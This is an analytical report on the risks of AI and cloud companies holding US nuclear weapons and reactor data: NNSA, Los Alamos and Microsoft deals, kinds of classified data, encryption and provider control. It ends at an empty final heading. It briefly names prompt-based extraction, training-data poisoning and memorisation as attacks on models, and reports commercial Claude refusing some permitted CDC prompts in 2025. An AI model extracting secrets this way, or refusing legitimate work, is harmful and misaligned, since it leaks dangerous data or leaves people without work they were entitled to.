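# AI companies and sensitive nuclear data in the cloud: risks to deterrence, non-proliferation and the balance of power

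## What is the worry, and which nuclear data are sensitive?

Sensitive nuclear data are records that could help someone build a nuclear weapon, find or disable another country's nuclear forces, or break into a nuclear plant. For most of the atomic age, governments and their contractors kept such records on paper or on computers they owned. Weapons laboratories, reactor builders and regulators now store or process some of these records with a few outside companies, here called providers, which supply cloud computing, AI models or both. Their US customers include the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads.

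In November 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, published *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), which warns that the companies' possession of sensitive nuclear data "may lead to nuclear destabilization and proliferation, and further entrench power asymmetries". Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the means to make them, to states or groups that lack them. Most of the report concerns reactor safety: pressure on radiation limits, errors in machine-written licensing documents, and untested small reactors. The argument about data takes up only a few pages and rests on a handful of quite different cases.

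### The cases behind the warning

Microsoft offers a tool that drafts the documents a company needs to license a nuclear plant. In *Microsoft AI for Nuclear Licensing*, a set of company slides from September 2024, Babayan wrote that licensing a new project takes ten years and costs $100 million, and that besides old licensing files, generative AI "also needs real-time and project specific data". Guerra and Khlaaf interpret this as a demand that regulators and plant operators hand over nuclear secrets.

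The slide doesn't support so strong a claim. Its heading is "Flood and Earthquake History", and its examples of the extra data are geographical and seismic records for the site. A later slide adds company and technology datasets, held in a government cloud that Microsoft describes as compliant with Part 810, the US rule on sharing unclassified nuclear technology with foreigners. So the tool may well take in export-controlled nuclear technology, which is unclassified know-how about reactors, fuel and enrichment that may go abroad only with government permission. Nothing in the slides points to weapons data. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government reactor research centre, has adopted the tool. According to the American Nuclear Society's *INL to use Microsoft's AI to streamline nuclear licensing* (2025), the tool assembles documents for people to check and performs no analysis of its own.

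Two further cases involve OpenAI. Lloyd's Register, a British firm that certifies ships, is working with Microsoft to apply OpenAI's models to the licensing of nuclear-powered shipping, and OpenAI has a partnership with the US national laboratories that includes nuclear weapons security. The laboratory work is much more closely related to weapons than anything in the Microsoft slides. Guerra and Khlaaf say that both projects would require someone to give OpenAI sensitive nuclear secrets, as training material or as inputs. They infer this from the purpose of the work, and they don't distinguish between giving data to a model and giving it to the company that made the model. If a laboratory runs a copy of a model on its own isolated computers, the company may never see the data. Westinghouse, the reactor manufacturer, instead trained a model called bertha on its own proprietary files.

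A month earlier, Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, had publicly asked whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to data this sensitive, as Gault (2025) reported in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, an article for the magazine WIRED. She was responding to a misuse filter that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had built with the NNSA to catch dangerous nuclear questions. The filter is a rather weak example of the problem. By Anthropic's account, the NNSA kept certain information classified and the company tested the filter on synthetic data, which suggests that both sides arranged the work to keep weapon secrets inside the government. Her question still applies to projects with other terms.

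### Where the argument could fail

The warning depends on three claims. First, the companies must actually hold the data. Second, they or their models must be able to use, keep or lose the data. Guerra and Khlaaf describe several ways this could happen. Outsiders could trick a model into disclosing data or poison its training material. A model could retain traces of its training data and reveal them when prompted. Employees with no nuclear background could mishandle secrets they do not recognise. Third, the leaked data must help someone build a bomb or make a nuclear state less sure that its forces would survive an attack.

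The worry about power, unlike the worry about proliferation, doesn't depend on a leak. A company that holds a weapons programme's data, or runs the machines the programme depends on, might gain leverage over its customer even if the data stays secure. Excellent security would therefore address only the worry about proliferation.

Guerra and Khlaaf never define "power asymmetries", so it is also less clear than it should be whose power is in question. In their introduction, they connect the asymmetries with AI companies buying up nuclear electricity and present them as a possible cause of destabilisation. Thirty pages later, they present both the asymmetries and destabilisation as possible results of holding nuclear data, with the public and nation-states both losing out. The phrase could also mean a wider gap between countries that have large AI companies and countries that do not, though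 Guerra and Khlaaf do not develop that reading.

They add that plant operators, regulators and AI companies have failed to recognise, or at least to admit, how AI could make nuclear know-how easier to acquire. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) makes the milder complaint that nobody yet understands well what AI means for nuclear safety, security and safeguards. That is a reason to examine each claim separately and to be wary of anyone who is certain either way.

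### Clouds and models

Cloud computing means renting computers remotely. The provider owns the data centres, and customers buy storage and processing as they need them. Both use the control plane, the administrative layer for creating, changing and shutting down everything that runs on the cloud. In an ordinary commercial cloud, many customers share the same hardware, and software separates their data and workloads. Providers also build separate clouds for governments, some of which are air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from the public internet and other outside networks. Data "in the cloud" can therefore be on a shared public service or in a locked room on a laboratory's own site, and these carry very different risks.

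A large language model, the kind of AI at issue here, is essentially a very big file of numbers called weights. During training, software shows the model some text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Anyone who obtains the finished weights can copy them like any other file.

Inference means running a trained model on an input to produce a reply. It does not change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing from the exchange after the session ends, although the service running it may keep a log. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new data, usually a narrower set. The model may store some of that text closely enough to reproduce it later, which researchers call memorisation. Any copy of the weights then also contains the stored text.

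Babayan's slides show both inference and training in one diagram. An engineer asks for a section of an application. A coordinating program queries the archive of old licences, the site's geographical and seismic records and the company's internal files. It merges the results and passes them to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which writes a draft for a person to review. All of this is inference, which leaves GPT-4 unchanged. But the diagram also has a box for small language models with fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned model could retain some of the data it was trained on. Guerra and Khlaaf write that secrets would reach OpenAI through training "or as inputs", but the two routes differ greatly in risk.

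### What the secrecy protects

Nuclear deterrence works by convincing an opponent that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1958 paper by the defence analyst Albert Wohlstetter for the American think tank RAND, made the classic case that owning nuclear weapons does not automatically deter. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If a force is vulnerable to surprise attack, an enemy has a reason to gamble on striking first in a crisis, as The Defense Post (2024) summarises the argument. Wohlstetter set six requirements that a retaliatory force must meet. It must be affordable to maintain in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, have the range to reach its targets, get through active defences such as interceptors, and overcome passive ones such as shelters. Strategic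 stability is the condition in which no nuclear state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for new weapons. Data can upset it by helping an enemy make the force fail any one of the six requirements, most obviously by revealing where the weapons are or how the order to fire is transmitted.

Non-proliferation policy tries to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small by controlling both material and knowledge. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that civil nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Inspectors cannot measure what an engineer has learned, so governments also restrict know-how through classification and export permits. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018) explains the reasoning for uranium enrichment.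 Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a weapon, and it is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes costly and elaborate methods. Withholding the details of how to do this efficiently may discourage a country from trying.

History suggests that "may discourage" is suitably modest. Wellerstein (2022), in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, recalls that scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, campaigned after the war on the slogan that there was "no secret" to the bomb, meaning that any well-funded laboratory could rediscover it. In 1979 the activist Howard Morland pieced together an account of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources, and the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing it. Secrecy of this kind delays bomb-makers and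 raises their costs. How much time and money a leaked file would save them depends heavily on what is in it.

### Five kinds of nuclear data

American law puts the core of this knowledge in its own category, called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. Restricted Data classified as Secret, meaning that its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, is labelled Secret/Restricted Data (S/RD).

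Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from birth. Wellerstein explains that Congress in 1946 made this information secret because of its content, whoever discovers it, and gave officials the power only to narrow the category. A classification expert therefore only has to identify Restricted Data in a document, not declare it. Nobody knows whether this could bind a private citizen, because the government dropped the *Progressive* case before the appeal judges ruled. Current regulations are also less strict than "secret from birth" suggests. Under *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* in the Code of Federal Regulations, new information qualifies only if its release could reasonably cause "undue risk", and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing whether information that a private party generated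 on its own qualifies. It is therefore unclear how the law would apply to a company whose model composed a plausible weapon design.

Restricted Data is a legal category, though, and it is too broad for judging the warning. It helps to distinguish five kinds of nuclear data, because each does harm in a different way.

| Kind of data | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead design and test data | Dimensions of a component, or the amount of plutonium in it | A state builds its first weapon or a better one |
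| Force locations, readiness and command data | Which ship at sea carries weapons, or how quickly a unit can fire | An attacker destroys the force, or blocks the order to retaliate |
| Enrichment and reprocessing know-how | Rotor construction and speed in a gas centrifuge | A state reaches bomb material sooner and more cheaply |
| Reactor design and licensing files | Cooling system drawings, or a flood review for a new site | A rival copies the design, or corrupted documents hide a safety fault |
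| Plant security and safeguards records | Guard routines, alarm layouts, material inventories | Intruders steal material or sabotage the plant, or a state hides a diversion |

A warhead design file could help someone build a bomb, but it would not reveal a submarine's location as a patrol schedule could. Congress recognised this difference in 1954, when soldiers who stored and moved the weapons needed to know about their use but not their design. It created a second category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. The Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* page defines it as information related primarily to the military use of atomic weapons. In practice, it includes stockpile numbers, storage sites and targeting. Guerra and Khlaaf mention "destabilization and proliferation" together, but a leak would usually have to contain both design and operational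 records to cause both.

Files on a warhead's vulnerabilities are an exception because they could show an opponent how to defeat it in flight, which bears on Wohlstetter's hurdle of getting through active defences. Naval reactors are another exception. The Department of Energy treats virtually all information about them as potentially classified, and details of a submarine's propulsion could plausibly help someone hunting for it.

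For the licensing tools, the most important distinction is between fuel technology and reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf call the knowledge needed for power plants and for weapons "analogous". That is fair for enrichment, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer, bomb material, but it overstates the case for reactors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials presume that information on civil power reactors is unclassified, but they exclude enrichment technology from that presumption. They presume that the details of critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data, yet they presume that reprocessing technology is unclassified, even though states use it to extract plutonium from spent fuel. An unclassified file is therefore not necessarily harmless to non-proliferation.

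The Energy Department has declassified all information on the design and operation of commercial, test and research reactors. Most of what a licensing tool handles is therefore not classified, though much of it may still be commercially valuable or subject to export control. The AI Now Institute's follow-up, *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, focuses on a different danger. It calls for a federal ban on the ground that generative AI makes mistakes, and that a small mistake in a safety document could lead to a release of radiation. That objection would apply even if a company kept every file secret.

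Much of the material in security records is unclassified but still dangerous. The Department of Energy has a separate label, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, for material that someone could use to get around a facility's defences. An application for a licence to operate a reactor in the United States has to include a plan for protecting the site from attack, so one licensing project can contain both routine data, such as rainfall history, and the arrangements for guarding the site.

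## Which companies hold nuclear data now, and on what terms?

In June 2026 the NNSA opened a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The weapons laboratories, by contrast, run OpenAI's model on a supercomputer of their own. Microsoft mainly handles unclassified nuclear files, some of which are probably export-controlled. Nobody has published a full list of such deals. The public ones are known from press releases, spending records and a few news reports, and there may well be others that are secret.

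### Amazon's cloud for weapons data

The S/RD Enterprise Cloud, which NNSA (2026) launched on 30 June, is the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" to process Secret/Restricted Data. This apparently means that one approval covers the whole weapons complex, so laboratories and factories in different states can work in the same environment. NNSA lists its uses as product development and digital engineering, advanced computing and simulation, and data analysis. Engineers can hardly develop a warhead component without recording its dimensions and materials, so the cloud very probably contains warhead design data. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it also holds records of where weapons are or how orders to fire them are transmitted, which belong mainly to the armed forces.

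NNSA did not name the building or the AI model, if there is one. It also did not say who administers the cloud from day to day or who holds the encryption keys, which make scrambled files readable. David Appel, an Amazon vice-president, spoke of the company's "purpose-built government cloud infrastructure". That suggests one of the separate clouds that Amazon runs for government customers, though it could also describe equipment on government land. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for its government clouds, including those for Secret and Top Secret data, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. Amazon also describes giving the national laboratories access to its own chips and to leading AI models, but doesn't say whether any of those models run in the new cloud.

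NNSA first committed $10 million to a trial called the AWS Genesis Demonstrator, which took effect on 5 January 2026, according to the contract record in Federal Compass' *NNSA Administration Offices Awarded Contracts*. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA explores pilot project with AWS for Genesis, fed spending site says* (2026) reported that the full contract is worth up to $30.7 million and went to Amazon without competing bids. NNSA's Weapons Activities office is paying for the work, which should last until 2027. A spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* said the aim was to "rapidly validate core AI concepts within a secure, classified cloud environment". Amazon offered no details, so it is unclear what data the trial involved, which model it tested, or how well it went. NNSA had its authorised cloud within six months, but has not publicly explained how far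 the cloud was based on the trial.

### OpenAI's model on a government supercomputer

Los Alamos brought an OpenAI model to its data instead of sending the data to OpenAI. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), one of the three NNSA laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons, announced in January of that year that it would install one of OpenAI's "o-series" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, its newest supercomputer. Microsoft would help with the installation, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). In May, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights.

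Sources disagree about when Venado moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), published in mid-May, described the move as already under way, while Vox dates it to August. By 28 August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on that network for researchers from the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced. Venado is a government computer built with 2,560 NVIDIA chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with one suited to AI.

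The laboratory's stated uses include studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Staff told Vox about more direct weapons work, such as looking for a high explosive that is less likely to go off by accident and making parts of the deterrent cheaper and easier to manufacture. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* quotes OpenAI's original, narrower description of its nuclear work, which was to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons.

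Vox also reports that the model "now has access to" some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons. "Access" could mean several things, because a model on a classified network does not automatically read every file on it. It processes what users type and any files that they or their programs pass to it. Los Alamos has not published a list of the datasets involved or said whether anyone has fine-tuned the model on them.

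When OpenAI announced the deal, which was to give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its models, it promised that its own researchers with security clearances would provide "careful and selective review of use cases". A few OpenAI employees may therefore learn what weapons scientists want from the model, even if no file leaves Los Alamos. The public record does not show how much they see, and this is one of its more important gaps.

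Moving Venado cut off several unclassified science projects, which is partly why the laboratory wants two more AI machines, called Mission and Vision. One will be used for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. Vox expected both in the summer of 2026, but in July NNSA (2026) gave 2027 and 2028 as the dates for full deployment, with only a first test server due that summer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build the machines with NVIDIA processors. NNSA did not name a supplier for the AI models that will run on them.

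### A model of the laboratories' own

The three weapons laboratories are also training a prototype model of their own, called Chandler, which Sandia Lab News describes in *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025). They use federated learning, in which each laboratory keeps its data on its own computers and trains a copy of the model there. The laboratories then exchange the updated weights and average them into a single model, which goes back to each laboratory for the next round of training. They used free software from NVIDIA and Meta, but the method doesn't require either company to see any data.

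The reasons for building Chandler matter more for the future than the prototype does. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, said that commercial language models often do badly on questions specific to NNSA's work because they have not been trained on its specialised data. Si Hammond, a computing director at NNSA, said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets. In December 2025 NNSA asked AI developers and cloud companies for ideas on how to do this, including how to prepare data for training and develop AI on classified systems. It wants "self-improving" models for advanced physics and engineering.

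Most of the weapons work that officials have described so far involves running a model that has already been trained. NNSA wants more of the work to involve training, and the resulting weights may then contain traces of weapons data. Whether a commercial company helps with that training, and who controls the weights afterwards, will matter much more than who supplied o3.

### Claude in secret and unclassified settings

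NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a trial due to end in February 2025. Specialists tried to get the models to provide information that could help someone build a weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading AI model in a Top Secret environment before, and it relied on its partnership with Amazon to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic did not disclose the findings. The tests led to the nuclear misuse filter. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs for the filter at a classification level it could share with Anthropic.

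This may not count as holding nuclear data, because NNSA was testing what information the model could already provide and had no reason to hand over its archives. But an expert's questions can reveal which details the expert considers important, so this is presumably why the tests took place in a Top Secret setting.

In July 2025 Anthropic extended a commercial version of Claude to the whole staff of Lawrence Livermore, about 10,000 people. The service was for unclassified material, although Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* lists nuclear deterrence first among the fields of research that would benefit. A more secure version that the company was still preparing, which was meant to meet a government standard called FedRAMP High, would also handle only unclassified data, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available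 at major national lab*. Scientists can work on deterrence without typing secrets into a chatbot, but the arrangement relies on thousands of people recognising what they may not type.

Much of this may no longer be in place. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and by March the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

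Sandia has a similar service from Microsoft. *Genesis Mission* (hekobyls, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes it as a private installation of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud for sensitive but unclassified data. The post also advertises separate Azure clouds for Secret and Top Secret work. Microsoft could use these to compete with Amazon for weapons data, but the post gives no example of a nuclear customer using them.

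### The Genesis Mission

Many of these deals now come under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting the computers, data and instruments of the department's 17 national laboratories and adding AI. Two dozen technology companies, including Amazon, signed up as partners in December 2025. In July 2026 the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) named nearly 300 projects in energy, science and national security.

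A year after the launch, about 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium, up from about 40 in July, and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help. About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Even so, the mission's director, Darío Gil, said it was "limited by funding", and both chambers of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office. These figures, from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, suggest that the government depends on companies' contributions to reach the scale it wants.

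Not all 70 members should be counted as holders of nuclear data, because much of the mission concerns subjects such as materials, fusion and the electricity grid. Amazon's cloud is the only place NNSA has publicly named for its first Genesis work on classified data.

The companies have a reason to want more than hosting fees. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that AI developers are running short of good training data. The laboratories have decades of experimental records and can produce new data by simulation. CSIS adds that classified weapons systems remain on air-gapped networks, so the data companies can most easily reach is the unclassified research around those systems.

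Some contract terms are public. A clause from July 2026 in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) sets conditions for one round of Genesis research awards. Fermilab is a physics laboratory, but the clause applies to any national laboratory that wins such an award and to the companies that work under it. For projects that are not fully open:

- A company may not give non-public data to anyone under the control of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Belarus or another listed country unless the department agrees in writing. For two years after the project ends, the same rule applies to all other foreign-controlled organisations.
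- If a company with rights to the data gets into financial trouble, and the department sees an unmanageable risk that the data could reach a listed country, the company's access ends immediately.
- A company may keep the data and models it develops confidential for up to five years, and sometimes longer, after which the government can use them without restriction.
- The parties must agree at the start who owns the "AI artifacts", a term that includes datasets, prompts, outputs and model weights.

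The terms on foreign access are fairly strict. The terms on ownership require an agreement about who keeps the weights but don't specify who that must be, so a company could keep a model trained on laboratory data in one project and have to surrender one in another. The clause covers only those research awards. The contracts for the Amazon cloud and for OpenAI's model at Los Alamos are separate, and their terms on foreign access and ownership are not public.

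### Deals since the summer of 2026

No further cloud for Restricted Data was publicly known by early December 2026. NNSA did choose Amentum, an engineering contractor, for an AI data centre at its Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The planned public-private partnership would pair a 1-gigawatt data centre with its own power supply. The proposal covers land, buildings and electricity, but does not yet specify whose data the centre would process.

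The Defense Department has gone further, and with more companies. In 2026 it opened classified military networks to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection AI, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The article describes uses in analysis, logistics and large-scale data processing, and does not mention anything nuclear. But the armed forces keep the records of where nuclear weapons are and how ready they are, so these contracts probably deserve closer attention than NNSA's from anyone worried about deterrence.

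### Reactor and fuel data

The civil projects use data ranging from public archives to trade secrets. Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, used a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to train its search models on documents that the US nuclear regulator already publishes. A leak of that training data would reveal nothing new, although a good search tool might make scattered facts easier to find.

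Lloyd's Register announced its project with Microsoft in March 2025. Guerra and Khlaaf quote its description of a tool that analyses "historic nuclear licensing data" to help engineers draft new permits. Regulators publish many such records but withhold the commercially sensitive parts, and it is unclear from the description whether the tool uses those parts. Westinghouse's bertha, by contrast, uses proprietary files, though a company that trains its own model has less need to give such files to an AI developer.

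Microsoft's work with Idaho National Laboratory, which became public in July 2025, probably mixes public and private files. hekobyls writes that the tool drafts documents from "existing technical materials" but does not specify whose. Babayan's slides include an export-compliant cloud, which suggests that some of the files are private, since a company would hardly need one for public records alone. Amazon works with the same laboratory, whose director, John Wagner, said in December 2025 that Amazon's AI had shown it could cut design work from years to months. He did not describe the data involved.

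Prometheus, a Genesis project, is much larger than these efforts. Idaho leads it with three other national laboratories and more than 20 companies. It is due to receive $60 million over three years if Congress provides the money, according to HiddenLayer (2026), an AI security firm taking part. It covers reactor design, licensing, construction and operation, fuel manufacture, and the management of old nuclear documents. The department aims to use AI to build reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*.

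SHINE Technologies, a member of Prometheus, is developing a way to recycle used reactor fuel. The company says in *SHINE Selected for Two DOE Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) that it will contribute data from its recycling work. It will also lead a separate project with Argonne National Laboratory to build an AI tool for designing better recycling plants. The tool will draw on two Argonne programs, one that models the chemistry of separating used fuel and one that models how a whole plant fits together.

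Recycling is another name for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. SHINE's purpose is commercial, and its data may be of little use to a weapons programme, but reprocessing is a more sensitive subject for non-proliferation than the flood histories and licensing forms that have attracted most of the criticism. SHINE has not specified which records it will share, whether they are export-controlled, or whose computers will store them.

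### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Nuclear data | Computers and building | AI model | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA tests of Claude, from April 2024 | Experts' questions about weapons | Top Secret environment, with Amazon's help | Claude 3 and 3.5 Sonnet | Findings |
| OpenAI at Los Alamos, classified since 2025 | Weapons research | Government supercomputer at the laboratory | o3 | Datasets; what OpenAI's reviewers see |
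| Chandler, prototype by December 2025 | Data from three weapons laboratories | The laboratories' own | The laboratories' own | Whether any of the data was classified |
| AWS Genesis Demonstrator, January 2026 | Not specified | Classified Amazon cloud | Not named | Tasks and results |
| S/RD Enterprise Cloud, June 2026 | Restricted Data up to Secret, very probably including warhead designs | Amazon cloud, location not named | Not named | Who holds the keys and runs the system |
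| Claude at Livermore, July 2025 | Unclassified work, some related to deterrence | Commercial service | Claude | Whether it survived the 2026 contract review |
| Microsoft at Sandia, by February 2026 | Sensitive but unclassified | Private area of Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI models | Model version and location |
| Microsoft and Lloyd's Register, March 2025 | Past licensing records | Probably Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI models | Share of private files |
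| Microsoft and Idaho, July 2025 | Licensing files, some probably export-controlled | Microsoft's cloud | GPT-4 in the 2024 slides | Whose files |
| Westinghouse's bertha | Proprietary reactor files | Unclear | Westinghouse's own | Where it runs |
| Atomic Canyon and Oak Ridge | Public regulatory documents | Laboratory supercomputer for training | Atomic Canyon's own | Any private files that customers add |
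| Prometheus, 2026 | Reactor, fuel and recycling data, old documents | Unclear | Unclear | Which files companies share |

### What NNSA expects to gain

NNSA wants to use a commercial cloud partly so that a laboratory designing a component and a factory making it in another state can use the same design tools and see the same files. It also expects faster simulation and analysis. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that Williams made a broader argument at an Amazon conference on the day the cloud opened. He said his agency had been the world's leading customer for supercomputers for 30 years because it needed them to model thermonuclear explosions. Companies now invest far more in AI than the government does, so the agency can no longer set the pace or spend five to seven years buying a system. In a cloud, the provider keeps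 the equipment up to date.

This is a reasonable argument about procurement but a less convincing reason to put the most sensitive files in a company's cloud. The best evidence of faster work comes from Aires Tide, a test vehicle that the three weapons laboratories and NNSA's Kansas City factory designed with AI and supercomputers and built partly by 3D printing. Scientists dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in two successful tests in May 2026. NNSA (2026) reports that developing it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing, but does not separate the contribution of AI from that of 3D printing.

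The designers used two supercomputers, Venado at Los Alamos and El Capitan at Livermore. NNSA announced the result six days before it opened the Amazon cloud. So NNSA can get at least some of the speed it wants from computers in its own laboratories. The cloud might also make it easier for sites to work together and quicker to get access to new equipment, but NNSA has not yet quantified either benefit.

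## What can a provider see, copy or switch off?

A company that stores or processes a customer's file may be able to do four things: read it, copy it to somewhere the customer does not control, change the software that processes it, or end the service. In practice, a company or person can have one of these abilities without the others, though critics who say that a company "holds" nuclear data usually don't distinguish between them. A technician who walks out of a data centre with a disk has a copy, but can't read it if the contents are encrypted and the key is elsewhere. The firm that wrote the disk's software may never see a file, but its next update could change how every such disk behaves.

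A provider's ability to read and copy data matters most for proliferation and the safety of nuclear forces, while its ability to end the service matters for leverage over customers. The ability to change the software affects all of these, because whoever writes a program that handles readable data could make it send copies elsewhere, falsify results or stop working. This power is also the hardest to take away from a supplier, because customers need the supplier to fix bugs and security holes.

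If a provider holds the encryption keys, a contract forbidding it to read stored files works only as long as its staff obey. Withholding the keys protects the files better, because the provider then couldn't read them even if ordered to.

### Encryption and its limits

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can recover it. Data is "at rest" when stored on a disk or tape, "in transit" when moving along a cable, and "in use" when held in a computer's working memory while a program acts on it. Cloud companies routinely encrypt data at rest and in transit, so a thief who steals a disk or a spy who taps the line can't read it, but data in use is harder to protect.

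To process a document, a language model's software splits the text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers and multiplies those numbers by the model's weights, many billions of times. The numbers have to correspond to the real words, so the machine must decrypt the document first. While the machine is processing the document, anyone with deep enough control of it could in principle read the text. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by allowing calculation on encrypted data, but it is far too slow to be practical for running a large model.

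A provider's ability to read stored files also depends on who controls the encryption keys. A cloud typically encrypts each file with its own key and then encrypts that key with a master key, so whoever controls the master key controls access to every file beneath it. The provider may keep the master key. The customer may instead control it through a key service that the provider runs, which lets the customer decide who can use the key but leaves the hardware in the provider's building. Under the strictest arrangement, the master key stays on the customer's own device outside the cloud, and the cloud must send a request to that device whenever it needs to open a file. The customer then has a record of the requests and can refuse new ones, which makes the provider's stored copies unreadable. But once the device approves a request, the readable file is still in the provider's memory. Customer-held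 keys therefore limit when a provider could read a file, but do not stop it from reading files it is processing.

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. Some processors, including recent AI chips, can set aside a region of memory and encrypt it with a key that never leaves the chip. The provider's administrators can start and stop the work in that region but cannot look inside. Before sending a document, the customer gets a signed fingerprint of the loaded software from the chip, and releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches an approved version. This removes much of the provider's ability to read data and makes secret changes to the software harder. The provider can still turn the machine off, and the customer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have also broken several of these schemes, in some cases by attaching equipment to the machine, which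 a data centre operator has in its physical possession. NNSA has not said whether it uses confidential computing.

### One document in a commercial AI service

Suppose an engineer wants a model to summarise a 30-page classified report on how the explosive in a warhead ages. Uploading the report to an ordinary commercial service would be illegal, but tracing what would happen to it there shows what the law prevents.

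The engineer's browser encrypts the report and sends it to the provider, whose computers decrypt it. A misuse filter scans the text, the model writes a summary, and the service usually saves the report and summary in a log. The provider holds the keys to the traffic and normally to the log. It often keeps logs for some weeks, or longer if the filter has flagged an exchange, and employees may read flagged exchanges. Business customers can often negotiate for less logging, a ban on training with their data, or their own keys for saved conversations. Most of these terms limit the provider's permission to use the data more than its technical ability to do so.

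The provider also runs the control plane. It can remotely replace the model, adjust the filter or close the account, so it has all four powers. It can also interrupt a customer's work unintentionally. In 2025, the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These refusals, caused by Anthropic's settings for ordinary customers, held up the agency's work. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing before the court indicated that the agency suspected malice.

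Many customers use a model through a cloud company instead of the model's developer. When Azure customers use OpenAI's models, for example, Microsoft processes the documents they submit. Whether OpenAI receives any of that data depends on the terms between the two companies, so an outsider can't tell from the model's name who has the data.

### The same document in an air-gapped government cloud

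A report sent from a classified network travels over an encrypted government line to an air-gapped data centre. The provider built the site and employs the security-cleared staff who keep it running. Government administrators usually control accounts, storage and permissions. The company's staff maintain the physical machines and the control plane, which is a separate copy inside the isolated site. Prompts and logs stay there too, and nobody at the company's headquarters can log in remotely.

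Isolation is most effective against copying, because a file can leave only through an approved transfer point or with someone who carries it out. It is less effective against reading. If the company's key service holds the master key, or if its staff can log in to machines that are working on readable data, a few employees could read the report, though not the company as a whole. Reading it would be illegal unless their job required it, and they could not lawfully describe it to a chief executive who lacked the clearance.

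Software updates usually go into the site without any data coming back out. The provider's engineers write the new version outside, and cleared staff check it and bring it in, either on physical media or through a device that lets data flow only inwards. This slows the provider down and gives the government a chance to refuse an update, but the check is limited because no inspector can follow every line of a modern cloud's software. The provider would also find it harder to end the service suddenly, since it has no remote connection, but it could still withdraw the staff, spare parts and repairs that the cloud needs.

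### What the AI companies keep for themselves

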